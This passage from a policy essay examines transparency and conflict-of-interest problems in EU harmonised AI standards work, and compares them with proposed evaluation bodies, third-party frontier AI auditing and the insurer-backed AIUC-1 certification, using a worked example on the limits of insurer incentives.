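CEN-CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the organisations that cooperate in the work, so an outsider may be able to read every requirement in a standard and still not know why the committee chose it. If the committee discussed how much testing was enough, the minutes might record the assumptions that an auditor would otherwise have to guess. Publishing a rationale with each standard would give auditors much of this information without revealing who said what.

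Outsiders also can't easily find out who wrote a standard. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. Under the code of conduct, participants must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation when they use information from outside the official minutes. The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. That doesn't settle the complaint that big companies dominate the work. A headcount doesn't measure influence, and the complainant also wanted consultants to disclose their clients, who may be companies with an interest in the result.

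The complainant proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that such rules would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a good argument against excluding providers, but a much weaker one against publishing committee members' names and employers. The Commission's only answer on disclosure was that somebody would have to assess its effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

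Public money supports some participants who represent other interests. The Commission gives the consumer organisation ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on all kinds of standards, and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000. Trade union and consumer representatives jointly chair the AI committee's group on inclusiveness. According to the Commission, such organisations still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a lack of expertise in standardisation.

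### Proposed bodies and a private scheme

Harmonised standards don't yet cover evaluations of general-purpose models, and researchers have proposed other ways to check these evaluations. In 2024, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues suggested a GPAI Evaluation Standards Taskforce within the bodies that the AI Act had created. It would promote internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability (roughly, how easily different people can run the same evaluation). These are properties of a test result, so the taskforce would start closer to what users of an evaluation want than a reviewer starting from Article 17 would. It would still need thresholds for each quality and a way to check whether its standards achieved them.

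*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Brundage and colleagues, focuses on auditing companies. It proposes that outsiders with secure access to confidential information verify a developer's safety and security claims and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper defines four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the developer.

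Auditors can learn more by checking a company's claims as well as its conformance. An auditor might find that a laboratory fully followed a testing standard but that its claim about the model was false. That would be evidence against the standard too, as long as the auditor was free to publish it. An auditor who checked only conformance would pass the same laboratory.

Private certification is already for sale. In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The company combines certification with insurance against losses the agents cause. It made the standard's text public online and planned to revise it every quarter, much faster than the usual three years at ISO and IEC.

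An insurer has a financial reason to care whether the standard works, because false passes lead to claims. Over time, it could also collect the failure records that researchers have found hard to get. It would still have to separate the effect of the standard from the care taken by the companies that choose to buy a certificate.

Insurers have this incentive only for the losses they must pay. Suppose an agent's failure would cost its owner $200,000, which the policy covers, and cost other people $2 million, which it doesn't. A new requirement would cost $50,000 per agent and lower the chance of failure by five percentage points. It would save the insurer an average of $10,000 per agent (5% of $200,000) and save everyone, including the insurer, a total of $110,000 (5% of $2.2 million). The requirement is worth having, but an insurer that considered only its own costs would leave it out.

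The schemes differ in who pays, who may read the text and who can force a change:

| Scheme | Who pays | Who may read the text | Who can force a revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standards | The public pays for the Commission's review, and participants bear many of the drafting costs, some with EU grants | Anyone may request a cited standard, but working papers stay closed | Nobody can dictate the wording, but the Commission can refuse, restrict or withdraw the citation |
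| Proposed EU taskforce | Presumably the EU budget | Undecided, because no standards exist yet | Probably the EU bodies that house it |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | In most audit markets, the company under audit | The framework is public, but much of the evidence would be confidential | Whoever publishes the standards that the auditors use |
| AIUC-1 | Companies that want a certificate or insurance | Anyone, online | The company that publishes it, perhaps under pressure from insurers and customers |

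Suppose an outside auditor found that one of these standards, like the invented one, let a bad model pass 36% of the time. If the standard were AIUC-1, the auditor could write to the publisher, which could fix the text within months or ignore the letter. If it were a harmonised standard, the auditor would have to persuade the Commission, Parliament or a member state to act. A formal objection would have to show that the standard fell short of the law, so the 36% pass rate would matter only if the law required something that a test with that error rate failed to ensure.
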